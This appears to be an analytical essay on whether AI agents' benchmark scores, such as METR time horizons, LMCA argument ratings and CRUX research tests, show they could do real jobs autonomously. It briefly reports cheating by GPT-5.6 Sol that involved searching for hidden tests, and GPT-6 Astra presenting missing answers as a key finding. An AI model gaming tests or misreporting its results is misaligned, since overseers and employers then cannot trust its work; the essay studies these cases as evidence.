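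Some evidence on messier work has appeared since. CRUX, a project in which researchers give agents long real-world tasks and closely study the results, had an agent successfully develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that publishing involves steps that coding benchmarks leave out, such as signing the app. Development and submission cost about $25, according to 4o4-ai. The researchers warned Apple a month before they published their results, because agents could soon submit thousands of apps. So agents can complete a small, messy job, but this one was easy to judge because success only required the app to appear in the store.

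### Judging the result without a grader

Employers don't have hidden tests to check an agent's work, so the agent or its manager has to judge the work by reading it. When maintainers reviewed code that had passed hidden tests, they rejected about half of it. Some of the cheating that METR (2026) found in GPT-5.6 Sol involved searching for the tests.

METR tested a related skill in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement, one of which had models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people but does not give the size of the gap. For this task, METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) lists among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

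LMCA deals with questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) starts from the idea that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. The dataset has 951 critiques of short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several points, including how central its target is and how strongly it attacks that target, and then gave it an overall rating.

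One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise commits us to doing whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

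The main score measures how often a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting for more. If the human ratings are h₁ and h₂, the penalty is |h₁ − h₂| for a wrong order and zero for a right one. Reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would give a penalty of almost 1, while reversing two that the expert rated 0.30 and 0.35 would give 0.05. The average penalty over the dataset is 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5.

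The ranking compares models' ratings with those of one person, Emery Cooper, so it partly measures whether a model shares Cooper's taste. Cooper and colleagues also warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while their own long critiques are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising the style of a critique.

### Choosing what to do next

METR's other reported judgement task was closer to a researcher's job. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs.

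Press accounts of the results disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's account of Opus 5.5 is more specific because it quotes METR's rating. That rating is compatible with no design being useful if the bar marks a competent attempt and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. Neither account defines the bar, so the conflict remains unresolved.

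Both accounts also omit a human success rate for this task. Even experienced researchers have ideas for evaluations that their colleagues would not use, and "none useful" would mean less if only one in ten human ideas were useful. The change over a year is more informative, provided METR's staff applied the same standard throughout.

The CRUX team ran a longer test of the same ability. It gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the starting points of two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems in machine learning. The agent had six days, a computing budget and no scientific help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the agent completed a large amount of engineering work but made no substantive progress on either problem.

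Researchers who wrote the two human papers then reviewed the agent's papers on the scale that AI conferences use, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers complained of badly motivated experiments, no new contribution and very poor writing. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "proof by example". Nguyen also found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", which is a serious fault in work that a manager has to check.

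Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had worked on the same problems, so they may have judged a rival approach harshly. Leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. But a score of 1 is far below acceptance, and the reviewers' objections are specific. The people the researchers surveyed had given such a paper a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept, so the outcome surprised few of them.

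METR (2026) reports similar weaknesses in a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Earlier experiments suggest that such choices are hard to assess in advance. Reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Judging the proposals alone would have led to a more favourable conclusion about the model.

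### What mistakes cost

A failed run in METR's suite wastes only computing power, whereas an employee's mistakes can reach customers. The most damaging mistakes are those nobody notices. In Epoch AI's office test, for instance, GPT-6 Astra used a bad setting that caused answers to go missing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding.

Suppose an agent completes a job with probability p, and the finished job is worth V. A failure goes unnoticed with probability u and then does damage L. Ignoring the cost of running and checking the agent, its expected value is

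p × V − (1 − p) × u × L.

An agent that succeeds on half its jobs breaks even when the value of a successful job equals the share of failures that go unnoticed multiplied by the damage each one does. If one failure in five goes unnoticed, the agent is worth using only if an unnoticed failure does less damage than five successful jobs are worth. That is probably true for a draft of an internal report, but it may be far from true for a change to a payment system. The time horizon gives an estimate of the success rate, but not of how often failures go unnoticed or how much damage they do, so two models with the same horizon can differ greatly in what work an employer can safely give them.

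### A week of tasks and a week-long task

Most people's weeks consist of many smaller jobs. Suppose a week consists of 20 separate two-hour tasks, and a model has a 40-hour horizon and a success rate that falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did. METR's formula gives the model an 83% chance of completing each task. It would finish 16 or 17 of them on average, but would have only about a 2% chance of finishing all 20. Whether this counts as doing the week's work depends on whether someone is available to finish the other three or four.

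OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of delegated two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October. At that rate, a person would have to finish or redo far more of the 20 tasks, about 11.

Other weeks consist of one project in which Thursday's work depends on Monday's. How much a worker gains from extra time matters for such projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when both had little time, but worse when both had a lot, so the experts evidently gained more from the extra hours. Those agents are now old, and TH2 suggests that newer ones sustain much longer work. But Fithian found that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, so nobody knows how much harder a five-day task is than a one-day task.

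### Whether the gap is growing

Few people dispute that models do better on tasks that a program can check than on open-ended ones. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on work from its own employees than on METR's original suite. People disagree about what this gap means for the future.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether AI could automate AI research cover only the verifiable part of that research. Their main evidence is the two rejected papers. METR (2026) provides some evidence of progress on verifiable tasks, where it found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1. That finding rests mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest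 to train a small language model quickly, where a program measures the result.

LMCA offers a possible cause. Letting a model reason at length before answering greatly improves its mathematics but hardly changes how well it rates arguments. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over. If so, each new round of such training would widen the gap. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

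The opposing view is that open-ended performance is also rising but started lower. METR's messiness analysis was early support for this view. The same LMCA results also support it, since GPT-5's loss was 45% lower than that of GPT-4o, a model from a year earlier. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in designing evaluations is further support.

Both descriptions can be true of the same data. Suppose that each generation of models multiplies the odds of success by four on every kind of task:

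| | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Second generation | 80% | 31% | 49 points |
| Third generation | 94% | 64% | 30 points |

The gap widens and then narrows, although the two kinds of task improve at the same rate throughout. An observer who saw only the first two generations would report a growing gap. To show that open-ended work is really falling behind, researchers would need results from several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks. CRUX has published only one round of its research test, but plans to repeat it with better models and scaffolds. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

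Another reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that the gap matters less than it seems, because people can split a long project into parts that a program can check. The best evidence comes from mathematics and software. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a language where a program checks every line, and Carlini's agents wrote a compiler, testing it with existing test suites. Zhao's experiment with long chains of arithmetic also suggests that models make fewer errors when each part is a fresh task.

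Splitting a project is open-ended work too, though. Alpöge chose much of the direction of the proof, and Carlini's project had a published standard to follow. In the CRUX study, the agent completed much of the engineering, which is the checkable part of a research paper, but the papers still failed because the experiments were the wrong ones. The reply therefore works best for an organisation that keeps people to split up its projects. Such an organisation might get a great deal of work out of its agents, but the agents would not be doing that work alone.

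### Why public tests also understate ability

Other errors make models look weaker than they are. A model can fail a task it could do with a better scaffold or a larger budget, as GLM 5.2's olympiad scores and GPT-6 Astra's First Proof results showed. An employer with a valuable project would pay for the better set-up, but an evaluator with hundreds of tasks often can't.

The tests may also be too easy to find a model's limit. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a bound from the tasks alone. It needed background trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September,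 METR (2026) relied primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests as a complement. It had access to the model for 10 business days.

Public results also arrive late. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 110 days, it grows by about a third in those 47 days. The developer has the model even earlier, and may have a stronger one that nobody outside the company has tested.

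Correcting these errors would lengthen the measured horizon but do little to support most of the premises about the job. A larger budget doesn't make METR's tasks more like an employee's, and the agent in the CRUX study did not come up with better questions despite having six days and a computing budget. The premise about noticing errors is a partial exception, because a scaffold can add a second model to review the work. Public scores are therefore weak evidence in both directions. A model with a 40-hour horizon may still be unable to replace an employee for a week, and a company with a better model and more computing might succeed at something that failed in a low-budget public test.

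### What a direct test would need

A direct test of autonomy would give agents whole jobs. Evaluators would draw these at random from work an organisation needs done, before anyone knows which jobs agents do well. Each agent would get what a new employee gets, including the files, the tools and a manager's usual brief, and would have to find anything else it needed. It would also get the best available scaffold and a budget comparable to an employee's wages, so that a failure would be evidence of the model's limits.

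CRUX also recommends that evaluators fix in advance what help people may give the agent, publish its complete logs, and analyse those logs to describe what it did. Without limits on help set in advance, a hint from an engineer can turn a failure into what looks like an unaided success.

People would have to do the same jobs as the agents under the same conditions, because some jobs are impossible and some managers would reject any result. Reviewers should not know who or what did the work, and should not have competed on the same problem. They would record whether they would accept the result, how long they took to decide, and what damage any error would have done. Some errors emerge only later, so a second review after a few months would be worthwhile. Running an older model on the same jobs would show how fast agents are improving.

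Such a test needs about 96 jobs to estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. CRUX's research study had two jobs. If each job takes a week, the human comparison alone needs about two person-years of work, even with only one person per job.
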